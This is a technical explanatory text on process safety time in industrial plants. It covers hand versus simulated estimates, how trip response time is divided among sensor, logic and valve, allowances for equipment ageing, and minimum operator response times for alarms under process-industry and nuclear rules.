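Akintoye and Harrow used both methods on the design of a plant making para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. They studied the column that recovers xylene from a mixture of hydrocarbons. Safety reviews had already identified the scenarios that needed protection. For each scenario, they estimated the process safety time by hand from the design flow rates, then confirmed and adjusted the estimate with the simulation program Aspen HYSYS Dynamics. Their model covered the column, its surrounding equipment, the pipelines and the shutdown valves.

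They describe three scenarios, each starting from steady operation:

- **Hot gas from the compressor.** A condenser chills the vapour that leaves the column's reflux drum, and a compressor takes what does not condense. The simulation closed the valve that supplies refrigerant to this condenser, and the gas leaving the compressor became hotter.
- **High pressure in the column.** The simulation shut a valve on the line that carries vapour from the top of the column, so the pressure rose.
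- **Low liquid level at the bottom.** The simulation stopped the feed and also made the level transmitter fail, which caused the control valve to open fully and drain the column. Below 5 percent, Akintoye and Harrow assume that vapour breaks through into equipment meant for liquid.

The last column of the table turns their formula round to find the average rate at which each variable would take 20 minutes to go from the alarm set point to the limit:

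| Variable | Normal value | Alarm set point | Limit | Rate for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor outlet temperature | 62°C | 80°C | 120°C | 2°C per minute |
| Column pressure | 0.6 bar | 0.9 bar | 5.3 bar | 0.22 bar per minute |
| Liquid level | 33% | 20% | 5% | 0.75 percentage points per minute |

Akintoye and Harrow compared the intervals for all three variables with the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA's 2007 alarm guide recommended as a minimum for an operator to answer a safety alarm. All three intervals were much shorter, so they concluded that none of the alarms could count as a protection layer. The plant could still have the alarms, but it could not claim any risk reduction for them. Akintoye and Harrow then assigned each alarm a priority.

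The conclusion depends on the minimum they chose. Mukharror and colleagues cite an edition of the same guide for ten minutes as "very likely to be acceptable", and an interval of 12 minutes would pass that test but fail the stricter one. The design limit also matters, because the column could probably withstand more than 5.3 bar. An operator might therefore still succeed, and the finding is about what a designer may safely claim. Relying on the alarm would still not be sensible, because a plant should not plan to exceed its design limits.

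### How far apart the answers are

Published comparisons of the two methods are scarce. Soponpalarom, who presented in June 2026, gives two, both for high-pressure trips at gas facilities:

| Vessel | By hand | By simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet separator, field A | 5.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Suction scrubber, field B | 4.6 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The hand estimates are shorter in both cases, which Soponpalarom attributes to their conservative assumptions. The simulated time is nearly three times the hand estimate for the separator but less than a third longer for the scrubber, so a company could not correct its hand estimates by multiplying them all by the same factor.

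Suppose each trip needed ten seconds to act. Both would be too slow according to the hand estimates, but the simulation would show that the separator's trip was fast enough and confirm that the scrubber's was not. The simulation might therefore save the company from replacing a good valve on the separator, but it would only delay the replacement on the scrubber.

Two vessels are weak evidence that hand methods are generally conservative. In both cases, gas fills a vessel and an engineer can put an upper limit on the inflow. The runaway reaction and the column with the filling drum show how a hand estimate can be too long. Soponpalarom calls the simulated figure the "actual" process safety time, but it comes from another model, and the comparison includes no measurement from a real upset.

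### When a hand estimate is enough

Simulation takes more work than a hand estimate because it needs more information. According to an article on a distillation column in the refining magazine PTQ (2025), a dynamic model requires several things that a steady-state one does not, including equipment dimensions and elevation, pipe volumes, pump and compressor performance curves, the behaviour of each valve, controller settings and liquid levels. Engineers can collect much of this from drawings and records for an existing plant, but they have to assume some of it for a new one.

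The UOP engineers reduce the work by starting from ready-made models of common equipment with typical upsets already programmed, and by dividing large problems into smaller ones. *Dynamic simulation for process hazard analysis* (2024) reduced it by using a simulator that a refinery already had for training its operators. The paper cautions that every simulation has limitations, which people who know the process need to understand before using the results. A training simulator that reproduces normal operation well may still be poor at showing what happens when a vessel overfills.

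*Rigorous dynamic simulation methodology for scenario-based safety analysis of pressure-swing distillation* (Cui, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap in knowledge about how a model's configuration affects the results of a safety analysis. A figure such as 15.3 seconds is therefore easy to trust too much. The program calculates it to a tenth of a second from inflow or valve behaviour that may be uncertain by 20 percent. Running the model several times with less favourable inputs and using the shortest result is more informative than quoting a single run so precisely.

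Many trips don't need a simulation. If the engineer can put an upper limit on the rate, and the trip is still fast enough at that rate, a more accurate answer would not change the design. Hand estimates work well for gas flowing into a vessel through a valve of known size, or for a straight-sided storage tank with a known filling rate. If the trip fails the hand test by a wide margin, the company probably needs a faster trip or a lower set point, whatever a simulation would show.

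Simulation is worth its cost when the process safety time estimated by hand is close to the response time and the remedy is expensive. PTQ describes a similar practice for calculating how much vapour a relief valve must discharge. Companies commonly use a conservative hand method for new plants and often reserve simulation for modifications, where existing equipment limits their options.

Simulation is also the better method when the rate is likely to change partway, as it does when a drum fills up or one unit feeds back into another. A hand estimate may then be too long or too short, and the engineer cannot tell which from the estimate itself. Vestal and Falin's *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications* therefore uses different approaches for overfilled vessels, high pressure caused by excess heat, and high temperature. For a runaway reaction, the time to maximum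 rate is a better first estimate than one that assumes a constant rate, but neither it nor a simulation is much use without good laboratory data on the reaction.

An estimate from either method can go out of date. Soponpalarom reports several cases in which the process safety time was shorter than the safeguard's response time and the mismatch could have gone unnoticed. One cause was that operating conditions had drifted from the design assumptions. A larger inflow or a higher normal pressure shortens the process safety time without changing the trip, so testing the valve alone would not reveal the problem.

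## Dividing the available time among sensor, logic and valve

The available response time must cover every delay between the process reaching the trip set point and the plant reaching a safe state. Cenosco's program totals these delays by adding the response times of the slowest sensor, the slowest logic solver and the slowest final element. This is cautious for a trip that any two of three pressure sensors can trigger, because the trip normally acts as soon as the second sensor's reading reaches the set point. But if one of the two faster sensors has failed, the trip acts only when the slowest sensor's reading reaches the set point.

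Gould's article in PTQ (2025) gives typical times for common equipment, taken from a 2019 conference paper by his colleague Paul Garlick and others:

| Part | Equipment | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermowell | 5–40 s |
| Sensor | Pressure transmitter, mounted directly | 0.5–1 s |
| Sensor | Pressure transmitter, connected by a fluid-filled capillary tube | up to 10–25 s |
| Sensor | Level radar, guided along a probe | up to 8 s |
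| Sensor | Level radar, non-contacting | up to 2 s |
| Logic solver | Solid-state | 0.1–0.5 s |
| Logic solver | Programmable controller | up to 1 s |
| Final element | Motor trip | 0.1–0.5 s |
| Final element | Pneumatic shutdown valve | 0.5–1 s per inch of valve size |
| Final element | Hydraulic shutdown valve | 1–2 s per inch of valve size |
| After the trip | Motor running down | several seconds to minutes |

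### From the sensor to the process

Engineers describe the speed of a temperature sensor by its time constant, the time it takes to register 63.2 percent of a sudden change. If the temperature rises steadily, the reading from a sensor with a time constant of 20 seconds soon lags the actual temperature by 20 seconds. A sudden rise can take longer to register. If the temperature jumps from 200°C to 300°C and the trip set point is 290°C, the reading has to cover 90 percent of the jump, which takes 2.3 time constants, or 46 seconds.

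The time constant, which measures how fast the sensor responds, depends more on how well the sensor fits its thermowell than on anything else, according to *Maintenance of Process Instrumentation in Nuclear Power Plants*. *Aging of Nuclear Plant Resistance Temperature Detectors* (1990), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that a change of a few hundredths of a millimetre in the air gap between the two can alter the response time significantly. *Nuclear Plant Journal* (2019) reports that removing a sensor and putting it back in the same thermowell can change its response time by as much as 50 percent.

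Sensors in thermowells also generally respond more slowly as the flow past them falls, especially when the flow is already low (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). A trip that guards against a loss of flow may therefore have a slower sensor during the emergency than in normal operation.

The next delay is filtering. A transmitter or logic solver often smooths its readings so that electrical noise does not trigger a trip, but this also delays a real rise. A common type of filter, set to five seconds, delays a steadily rising reading by about five seconds, on top of the sensor's own lag.

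The logic solver then has to notice the high reading. It runs its program at fixed intervals, so a reading that crosses the set point just after one run has read its inputs must wait for the next. Rockwell Automation's *System Reaction Time*, a manual page for the company's controllers, gives the worst case:

logic delay = (interval between runs + maximum time allowed for a run) × 1.01

The factor of 1.01 allows for an inaccurate clock. A program that runs every 100 milliseconds and may take up to 50 milliseconds per run would need at most 152 milliseconds to react. If a run takes longer than its maximum, the controller registers a fault and goes to its safe state. If the signal passes through several controllers, *Interlock System Response Time*, a post on an instrumentation forum, adds the program time of each controller and the communication time between them. Some trips also include a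 deliberate delay so that a brief disturbance can pass, and this delay counts towards the total.

The final element is usually much slower than the logic. Compressed air holds a typical pneumatic shutdown valve open against a spring. When the logic solver cuts the power to a small solenoid valve, the air escapes and the spring pushes the main valve shut. A larger valve needs a larger actuator, which holds more air and takes longer to empty.

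The last delay is the process lag after the final element acts. Hot metal keeps giving off heat, and a pump or compressor can keep turning after its motor loses power.

Gould adds up the equipment delays for a trip that protects steam pipework at a British refinery. Sprays of water normally cool the steam, and if they fail, the trip closes an 18-inch pneumatic valve:

| Delay | Shortest | Longest |
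|---|---|---|
| Thermowell | 5 s | 40 s |
| Logic solver | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Signal transmission | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Valve closing | 9 s | 18 s |
| Total | 15 s | 60 s |

The thermowell and the valve account for 14 of the 15 seconds in the fastest case and 58 of the 60 in the slowest. In Gould's simulation of a total loss of spray water, the available response time is 79 seconds, measured from when the steam reaches 400°C to when the wall of the older pipework downstream reaches its design limit of 280°C. The trip should therefore be fast enough, although Gould leaves the detailed calculation to the instrumentation engineer.

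### A standard allocation of ten seconds

Most trips are much faster than they need to be, so calculating a separate time for every component in every trip would be repetitive. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal recommends starting with a general requirement that every safety function act within 10 seconds. The sensor gets 1 second, the logic solver 1 second and the final element 8.

The valve gets most of the time because it is the slowest part. By his rule of thumb, a valve moves about one inch per second, so a 6-inch valve takes about 6 seconds to close. A modern transmitter or logic solver usually needs only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. The 1 second he allows for the sensor excludes the thermowell's delay, because his maximum equipment response time starts after that delay.

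Marszal insists on a separate time for each component because different people supply the components. The valve manufacturer has to know how fast the valve must close, and the programmer has to know how long the program may take to run. If the specification gives only "10 seconds" for the whole function, neither can tell how much of that time is theirs. The manufacturer might reasonably offer a valve that closes in 10 seconds, which would leave no time for the sensor and logic.

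The engineer then makes two checks on every function. One is whether the chosen equipment can meet the standard times. Marszal cites a 30-inch valve that cannot practically close in less than 30 seconds. The plant can allow this as an exception, which makes the whole function's response time 32 seconds, but only after confirming that the process leaves enough time. The exception then goes on the valve's data sheet.

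The other check is whether 10 seconds is fast enough for the process. It is far too slow for an overspeeding compressor, where Marszal says the function may have only a second or two, or less. That shorter limit also has to be recorded as an exception, and every component in the function must be fast enough to meet it.

### Does a trip need to act in half the time?

The rule of thumb that a trip should respond within half the available time can be hard to meet. The refinery's steam pipework allows 79 seconds, so the trip would have to respond in just under 40. The slow end of Gould's estimate is 60 seconds, which would break the rule despite being within the actual limit. Meeting the rule might mean buying a faster valve or changing how the plant measures temperature.

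*Interlock System Response Time* gives the usual argument for the rule, which is that the available time is uncertain. If a vessel fills 20 percent faster than the engineer assumed, 60 seconds of available time becomes 50. A trip that needs 55 seconds would then be too slow, but one that needs 29 would still work. The rule is also easy to apply early in a project, before anyone knows which valve the plant will buy.

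Marszal says the rule is unnecessary. He thinks some people have borrowed it from the Nyquist sampling theorem, under which a signal must be sampled at more than twice its highest frequency to be reconstructed. The theorem concerns how often to take measurements, not how long a valve may take to close. In Marszal's view, the function as a whole only has to respond in less than the process safety time. Chokshi (2026), in *SIF Response Time Calculations*, a webinar for the Institution of Engineering and Technology, also gives the full process safety time as the limit.

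Marszal is right about what the standard requires, but a trip that uses 19.9 of its 20 seconds would be a poor design. His method avoids this by allowing components more time than they need. It allows 1 second for a transmitter that needs 0.3 seconds, and 8 seconds for a 6-inch valve that needs 6. He and the supporters of the half rule therefore both allow for error, and the practical question is how large the margin should be for a particular trip.

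### Equipment that slows with age

To calculate the allowance, Dearden treats the gap between response time and available time as room for the equipment to slow down in service. For example, deposits can build up on a thermowell and delay its response, or a valve's seals can swell and increase the friction on its stem. The allowance does not cover a valve that suddenly jams, because the probability of failure on demand already accounts for that.

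If a new trip uses half the available time, its response time can double before it becomes too slow. To double over ten years, the response time must grow by about 7 percent a year, compounded, or by 10 percent of its original value each year. The half rule therefore applies this rate of ageing to all equipment, whether a valve handling dirty liquid or a contactor in a clean electrical cabinet. Dearden calls the rate "disconcertingly high" and would question the design of any function he expected to slow so much.

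He also calculates the growth that would use up smaller margins. The table gives compound growth per year:

| Share of available time used when new | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| 75% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

In place of the half rule, Dearden requires that the following hold at the end of the mission time, the period after which the plant restores the equipment to as-new condition:

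sensor time + logic time + final-element time < available response time − potential trip delay

The potential trip delay allows for a trip that acts slightly above its nominal set point. The pressure in Goteti's vessel rises by a quarter of a bar per minute, so a trip that acts 0.02 bar above its set point acts about 5 seconds late.

For each component, Dearden estimates the aged response time from its time when new, its percentage growth per year (G) and the mission time in years (M):

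aged response time = response time when new × e^(G × M ÷ 100)

He suggests a growth rate of 0.5 percent for logic solvers and electrical final elements, 2 percent for sensors and valves in clean service, and 7 percent where fouling, corrosion or swelling seals are likely.

Suppose a trip has 60 seconds available and a potential trip delay of 5 seconds, so the limit is 55. It has a sensor in clean service and a valve that is likely to foul:

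| Component | When new | Growth per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 10 s | 2% | 12.2 s |
| Logic solver | 1 s | 0.5% | 1.1 s |
| Valve | 18 s | 7% | 36.2 s |
| Total | 29 s | | 49.5 s |

This trip passes both tests. When new, it takes just under half the available time, and after ten years it is still 5.5 seconds under Dearden's limit. But if the plant kept the same equipment for 15 years, the total would reach 66 seconds. The half rule would not reveal this, because it does not include the equipment's age.

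The half rule can also exclude a sound design. A trip that cuts power to a motor might need 42 seconds in total, mostly for the motor to run down. If its response time grew by 0.5 percent a year, it would reach only about 44 seconds after ten years. That is well within the 55-second limit, but the half rule would require the trip to take less than 30 seconds when new.

Dearden's calculation allows for equipment slowing as it ages but assumes that the estimate of available time is correct. If the process in the first example actually left only 50 seconds, the limit would be 45 seconds, and the trip would become too slow in its ninth year. Margin used up by ageing cannot also cover a mistaken flow rate, but a plant can allow for both by using a cautious estimate of the available time in Dearden's inequality.

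The growth rates are the weakest part of his method. Dearden offers them "for want of anything better" and advises companies to use their own experience where they can. Research on nuclear temperature sensors is mixed. *Degradation of nuclear plant temperature sensors* reports early tests in which heat had essentially no effect on the response times of 13 sensing elements. But *Response time of nuclear plant RTDs* reports that nine years of periodic testing had found unacceptable response times in several plants for these resistance detectors, which are used in reactors.

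One reason for the difference may be that heating a sensor in a laboratory does not reproduce the vibration, shocks and handling that change its position in the thermowell. At one plant in the NRC study, 30 percent of the reactor coolant sensors were too slow, and one took 37 seconds when the requirement was 6. Installers had not seated them properly in their thermowells, and the plant had to shut down to correct the fault. Only a test of the installed sensors would have found it. No growth rate would have predicted it, and doubling the allowed time would not have covered the 37-second response.

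Nuclear plants can run this test without removing the sensor. A technician passes a small current through its wires, which heats the sensing element by about 5 to 10°C, and records how the temperature settles. The response time calculated from this record is within 10 percent of the response time to a real change in fluid temperature. According to the NRC study, testing once per fuel cycle, typically 18 months, is a reasonable way to manage ageing.

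Dearden recommends measuring growth in the same way, with tests perhaps 3, 6 and 12 months after installation and less often once the trend is clear. Suppose the valve in the example took 18 seconds when new and 20 a year later. Its growth rate would be ln(20 ÷ 18), or 10.5 percent a year, and the whole trip would pass its 55-second limit soon after its eighth year. But one early result is not enough to rely on, because if the 20-second measurement was one second too high, the true growth rate would be only 5.4 percent.

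A plant can use the expected end-of-life times as limits for these tests. The limit for this valve would be 36.2 seconds. Dearden requires repairs if a component passes its limit early. The trend also matters, because a valve that took 30 seconds after two years would still be below the limit but would have slowed by about 25 percent a year. At that rate, it would pass the limit before the end of its third year.

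### When several layers must act in turn

If a designer claims risk reduction from both an operator and a trip, each needs its own share of the time. Suppose a process takes 300 seconds to go from the alarm set point to the hazardous event. The operator needs 200 seconds to respond, and the trip needs 80. The designer must then place the trip set point where the process will reach it between 200 and 220 seconds after the alarm. If the process reaches it sooner, the trip will act before the operator has finished, and if it reaches it later, the trip will finish too late to prevent the event.

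If the trip needed 120 seconds instead, the process would have to reach the set point within 180 seconds of the alarm, but the operator needs 200, so no set point would suit both layers. An analyst could easily miss this by comparing each layer's time separately with the full 300 seconds. The safer choice is to give the trip the time it needs and claim no risk reduction for the operator, as Akintoye and Harrow did for the alarms on their xylene column.

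The relief valve on Goteti's vessel creates a similar choice. At the faster rate of a quarter of a bar per second, a 3-second trip is fast enough to protect the vessel but not to keep the relief valve closed, because the pressure reaches the valve's 4 bar set point 1 second after it reaches the trip set point. If the valve discharges something toxic, the company may want the trip to finish within that second.

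Plants sometimes have more than one trip against the same event. Gould requires each one to protect the system without relying on the others. An engineer must therefore make a later trip fast enough for the full rate of temperature rise, without assuming that an earlier trip has slowed it, because the later trip matters most when the earlier one has failed.

### When the equipment is too slow

If a trip is too slow, the plant can speed up the equipment, start the trip earlier or slow the process. In the example with 50 seconds available, the limit is 45 seconds, but after ten years the trip would take 49.5.

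The valve is the best place to save time. A valve that closes in 12 seconds when new, instead of 18, would reduce the ten-year total to about 37 seconds even if it fouled at the same rate. Keeping the slower valve but restoring it to as-new condition after five years would make the ten-year total about 39 seconds. Dearden also suggests choosing a design that is less prone to fouling.

Closing a valve faster can create a new hazard in a liquid pipeline, because suddenly stopping a long column of liquid causes a pressure surge called water hammer. For water moving at 2 metres per second, an almost instant stop can raise the pressure by about 24 bar, which may be enough to burst the pipe. If a pump drives the flow, stopping its motor may be better than closing a valve, provided the pump runs down quickly enough.

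A different sensor can save nearly as much time as a faster valve. If pressure reveals the problem as well as temperature does, replacing the 10-second temperature sensor with a directly mounted pressure transmitter would save at least 9 seconds. Where the plant has to measure temperature, the NRC study recommends plating the sensor's tip with silver or gold to reduce the effect of the air gap. Filling the gap with a heat-conducting compound did not work in the long term.

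Faster logic would save at most about a second here, so it is worth buying only when the whole function has to act within about a second. ITER's *Control systems* describes such a case at the experimental fusion reactor being built in France. Programmable controllers there handle protective functions that need to respond in 100 milliseconds to 1 second, and a separate, faster system handles others.

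Setting a trip to act earlier can gain more time than any change of equipment. In Gould's simulation of a total loss of spray water, the steam reaches 280°C after 6 seconds but takes 3 minutes 47 seconds to reach 400°C. Tripping immediately at 280°C would increase the available response time from 79 seconds to 5 minutes. Gould keeps the immediate trip at 400°C because an immediate trip at 280°C would also shut the system down in milder failures that the control system might correct.

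The plant could also measure something that changes sooner. On Marszal's reactor, a trip triggered by low coolant flow could act minutes before one triggered by high temperature. But the flow trip would not respond if the reactor overheated for another reason, such as too much of one ingredient, so the plant would probably still need the temperature trip.

Changing the process itself lengthens the time for every layer, including the operator. In the gas vessel example, the trip had 10 seconds to act when the inflow exceeded the outflow by 5 cubic metres per second. If the inflow is 8 cubic metres per second and the outflow is 3, fitting a plate with a small hole inside the inlet pipe could limit the inflow to 5.5 and reduce the net inflow to 2.5. Cutting the inflow by less than a third would then double the trip's time to 20 seconds, as long as the outlet stayed open.

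Doubling the vessel's volume would also give 20 seconds, because the same amount of gas would raise the pressure half as much. But the plate limits how much gas the plant can process in normal operation, and the larger vessel could release twice as much gas if it ruptured.

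## How much time an operator needs

A trip can often finish in 10 seconds, but a person answering an alarm usually needs minutes. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes an alarm that protects against a major accident as a chain of a sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries out that response. The sensor and the final equipment are much the same as in a trip, but the operator does the job of the logic solver and sometimes also turns the valve by hand.

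### What happens after the alarm sounds

Akintoye and Harrow divide the operator's response into detecting the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. When a high-level alarm goes off on a vessel that is filling with liquid, the operator has to notice it and then work out the cause. A blocked outlet, an excessive inflow and a faulty sensor can all set off the same alarm, and each needs a different response. Deciding what to do may mean choosing to stop production. The action may be a click in the control room, or a radio call to a colleague who walks out to the plant and turns a valve.

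Process lag reduces the time an operator has to respond, as it does for a trip. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a trade-site article, therefore sets the operator's deadline before the process reaches its limit.

Noticing the alarm can be the hardest step. In July 1994, lightning disrupted the oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and for several hours alarms sounded every two or three seconds. The operators did not realise that liquid was building up in one vessel, which overfilled and caused an explosion. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, reports that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. A response time measured in a quiet control room would not have shown how long they needed to respond under those conditions.

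The term "response time" can also mislead. EEMUA's glossary entry *Operator Response Time* defines the term as the time between the alarm and the point when action is required. This is the time available to the operator, but most people would take "response time" to mean how long the operator takes. An alarm record that gives a response time of 15 minutes could mean either, and an engineer needs both figures to know whether there is any margin.

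### Placing the alarm set point

One of the principles in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* is that alarm levels should give operators enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation escalates. If the plant also has a trip, the designer works backwards from the trip set point. For a level, pressure or temperature that rises at a steady rate:

alarm set point = trip set point − rate of rise × (operator's response time + margin)

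Imagine a vessel that separates liquid from gas upstream of a compressor. The liquid normally fills 50 percent of the vessel and sometimes reaches 60. If the outlet becomes blocked, the level rises by 1 percentage point per minute, and at 100 percent liquid enters the compressor and wrecks it. The trip set point is 95 percent, and the trip needs one minute to stop the inflow. The operator's response takes 12 minutes, including the process lag, and the designer adds a margin of 3 minutes. The alarm set point is then 95 − 1 × (12 + 3), or 80 percent, and events follow in this order:

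| Time after the alarm | Level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 80% | The alarm sounds |
| 1 minute | 81% | The operator notices it |
| 5 minutes | 85% | The operator works out that the outlet is blocked |
| 6 minutes | 86% | The operator decides to open a bypass and radios a colleague |
| 11 minutes | 91% | The colleague reaches the bypass valve and opens it |
| 12 minutes | 92% | The level stops rising |
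| 15 minutes | 95% | If nobody has acted, the trip starts |
| 16 minutes | 96% | The trip stops the inflow |
| 20 minutes | 100% | If the trip has failed too, liquid enters the compressor |

The margin also has to cover sensor errors. If the alarm sounded 1 percentage point late and the trip acted 1 point early, the operator would have 13 minutes instead of 15, leaving a margin of only one minute.

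A faster rise soon makes this arrangement impossible. At 2 points per minute, the alarm would have to sound at 65 percent, just above the normal range, where small disturbances might set it off. At 3 points per minute, it would have to sound at 50 percent, the normal level, so it would sound constantly. At that rate the trip, which takes one minute, would still have 100 seconds. On Goteti's vessel, where the pressure rises by a quarter of a bar per minute, the alarm would have to be set at zero to give the operator 15 minutes.

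### Minimum times in process plants

Designers start from a fixed minimum response time because they can't time operators on a plant that hasn't been built. The 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow applied to their xylene column comes from the 2007 edition of EEMUA's alarm guide, Publication 191, which EEMUA has revised twice since then. The current edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has separate sections on operator response times and on taking credit for alarms. A plant should take its minimum from that edition instead of from a paper that cites the 2007 text.

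Some companies accept less time. An article from The Petro Solutions gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum when the operator can act from the control room. Companies write the figure into their procedure for assessing safety integrity levels or into their alarm philosophy, the document that sets out how a site manages its alarms. If someone has to go out into the plant, the response could take considerably longer, and the team has to assess each case. The article draws on a textbook by Peter Clarke and cites no measurements, so it is better evidence of company practice than of how quickly operators can respond.

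The 15 minutes in the compressor example would satisfy the shorter minimum for a control-room action, but that minimum does not strictly apply because the response includes a walk to a valve. Lowering the alarm set point to 75 percent would give the operator 20 minutes, and lowering it to 65 percent would give 30, but either change would probably cause more false alarms.

Under the two main standards on alarm systems, a plant documents the response time for each alarm instead of applying one minimum to all of them. The American standard is the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), or ISA-18.2. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), or IEC 62682, is based on it. Under both, a team reviews every proposed alarm in a process called rationalization. Akintoye and Harrow list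 what the team records, including the alarm's cause, consequence and response time, and the operator's action. *Alarm Response Procedures*, from the safety consultancy exida, recommends putting the same information, including the allowable response time, on the operator's screen.

HSE treats alarms that protect against major accidents as "highly managed alarms", for which IEC has additional requirements on training records and testing.

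The 2022 edition of IEC 62682 made only minor technical changes. It is less clear whether the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 is still current. ISA planned to start work on the next version in 2023, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) webstore now labels the 2016 edition "historical", but another seller still lists it as current.

### The nuclear 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators are stricter. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects automatic systems to keep a plant safe for about 30 minutes without operator action, according to its 2024 guidance for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has a similar rule for existing reactors. A reactor's owner must justify any earlier operator action that the design depends on, and operators must practise it regularly in a full-scope simulator.

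The 30-minute rule is meant to make designers provide automatic systems that have enough capacity, for example enough cooling water that nobody has to start another supply early on. ONR states that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, a time that would differ for every event and every plant.

The premise is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly assumed in a 1982 estimate that trained operators fail ten times as often in the first, highly stressed period as they do later. These are plausible judgements rather than measurements.

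The rule guards against wrong actions as well as slow ones. During the 30 minutes, ONR expects operators to be able to start a safety system early or step in if one fails. They should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand.

In ONR's method, the safety case cannot rely on operators starting an action before 30 minutes, even if they would be ready sooner. Suppose they need 12 minutes to understand the problem and form a plan, then 5 minutes to start a pump. The safety case has to assume that they begin at 30 minutes and finish at 35. That is acceptable if the pump can start as late as 40 minutes and still bring the plant to a safe state. If the pump had to start by 25 minutes, the operators would probably manage with 8 minutes to spare, but a new plant would normally have to start it automatically. If they needed 38 minutes to form a plan, the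 assumed start would move to 38 minutes and they would finish at 43, missing the 40-minute limit.

Work outside the control room takes longer. When the control room directs the work, ONR wants the full 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus time for communication, travel and the action itself. A 2-minute call, a 10-minute walk and 5 minutes at the valve would bring the total to 47 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 60 minutes as a possible minimum for such actions, but ONR warns that even this may not be enough.

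The rules differ on when the 30 minutes begins. WENRA counts from the initiating event, and ONR counts from when the operator receives an indication of it. If the instruments take 5 minutes to reveal a fault, ONR's 30 minutes ends 35 minutes after the event. Other documents don't give a starting point. In 2008, a reviewer commenting on a paper about manual actions, in a file held by the NRC, asked "30' or so from 'what?'" and whether one of the figures was the least time an operator must have or the most an operator may take.

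### The American time criteria

The United States has no equivalent of the 30-minute rule, although the NRC considered a time criterion for more than twenty years. The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the question arose in 1978, when reactor designs still relied on operators to respond to certain upsets. In some pressurised-water reactors, for example, emergency pumps drew water from a storage tank after a pipe broke, and an operator had to switch them to recirculated water before the tank ran dry. The time available depended on the size of the break.

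The American Nuclear Society (ANS) had begun to write a standard for such cases, ANSI/ANS-58.8, to help designers decide early whether a person could start a safety system or whether it had to start automatically. ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) covers what operators do after the reactor has tripped automatically. It specifies the minimum time a design must allow before its safety analysis may count on an operator's action. These times include a safety margin, and ANS did not intend them as targets for training or procedures.

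The criteria had little evidence behind them. According to an NRC report, an early version acknowledged that there was no adequate database but stated that designers needed guidelines anyway. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes how a working group later checked the times against newer industry data. Even so, when the NRC's staff proposed in 1995 to adopt the 1994 standard, the commission's advisory committee on reactor safety objected because the technical basis was not available for review.

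Meanwhile, some plants were relying more on their operators. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) alerted reactor owners to a recent increase in such changes, including the use of operator actions in place of automatic ones. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without adding requirements. Its staff concluded that better training, plant-specific simulators and new emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

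The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (ANS, 2019; reaffirmed 2024), covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time requirements for manual actions. It puts more weight on checking the times at each plant, which seems sensible given how little data supported the original criteria.

### Reactors that can wait for days

Some newer reactors can go much longer without an operator. The US Department of Energy's *What Should I Do if a Small Modular Reactor Loses Off-Site Power?* (2020) describes a small reactor designed by NuScale Power that cools itself without additional water, power or operator action. NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* says the design is intended to let the reactor cope for at least 72 hours without alternating current, using only installed equipment. A large pool of water around the reactor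 absorbs the heat.

The 72 hours refers to power and equipment after an extended loss of electricity. Other faults may leave less time, so it is not a new minimum for operators. Regulators have not lengthened their rule, which is still 30 minutes in ONR's 2024 guidance. But the design shows that a slower process can remove the need for a quick human response.

### When a plant may rely on a person

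If the process leaves less than the minimum time, the plant should automate the response. If it leaves more, the plant may count an operator as a protection layer, but only after showing that the operator can finish in time.

Time alone is not enough. Petro Solutions points out that the operator must be present whenever the upset could begin, which rules out relying on an operator at a site that is sometimes unstaffed, or one who is busy unloading a tanker. The response must not take anyone close to a vessel that may burst, although a longer valve handle may solve that problem. ONR adds that the available time may not be the main influence on how well an operator performs, since training, procedures and the layout of the controls also matter.

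ONR allows some exceptions to the minimum. A crane driver may get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, can easily recognise the few possible faults and always responds by stopping. The company running an existing plant may also argue for an early operator action, but it has to show why automation is not reasonably practicable.

Human Factors 101 is stricter about major hazards, for which its author's principle as an inspector was that safety must not depend on a person responding to an alarm. HSE's report on Milford Haven made a similar recommendation. A plant can follow both this principle and the decision rule by letting the operator act first, with an automatic trip as backup, as in the compressor example.

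### Checking that people can do it

A site can reasonably start by estimating on paper how much time an operator needs. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, by Stack and Delanoy, describes a tool developed at Dow Chemical for this purpose. A safety team identifies how quickly the response has to succeed, how long the operator needs to decide and how long the action takes, then adjusts for conditions that affect human performance. Stack and Delanoy designed the assessment to take no more than 15 minutes, so a site can use it on many alarms and save practical trials for the most important ones.

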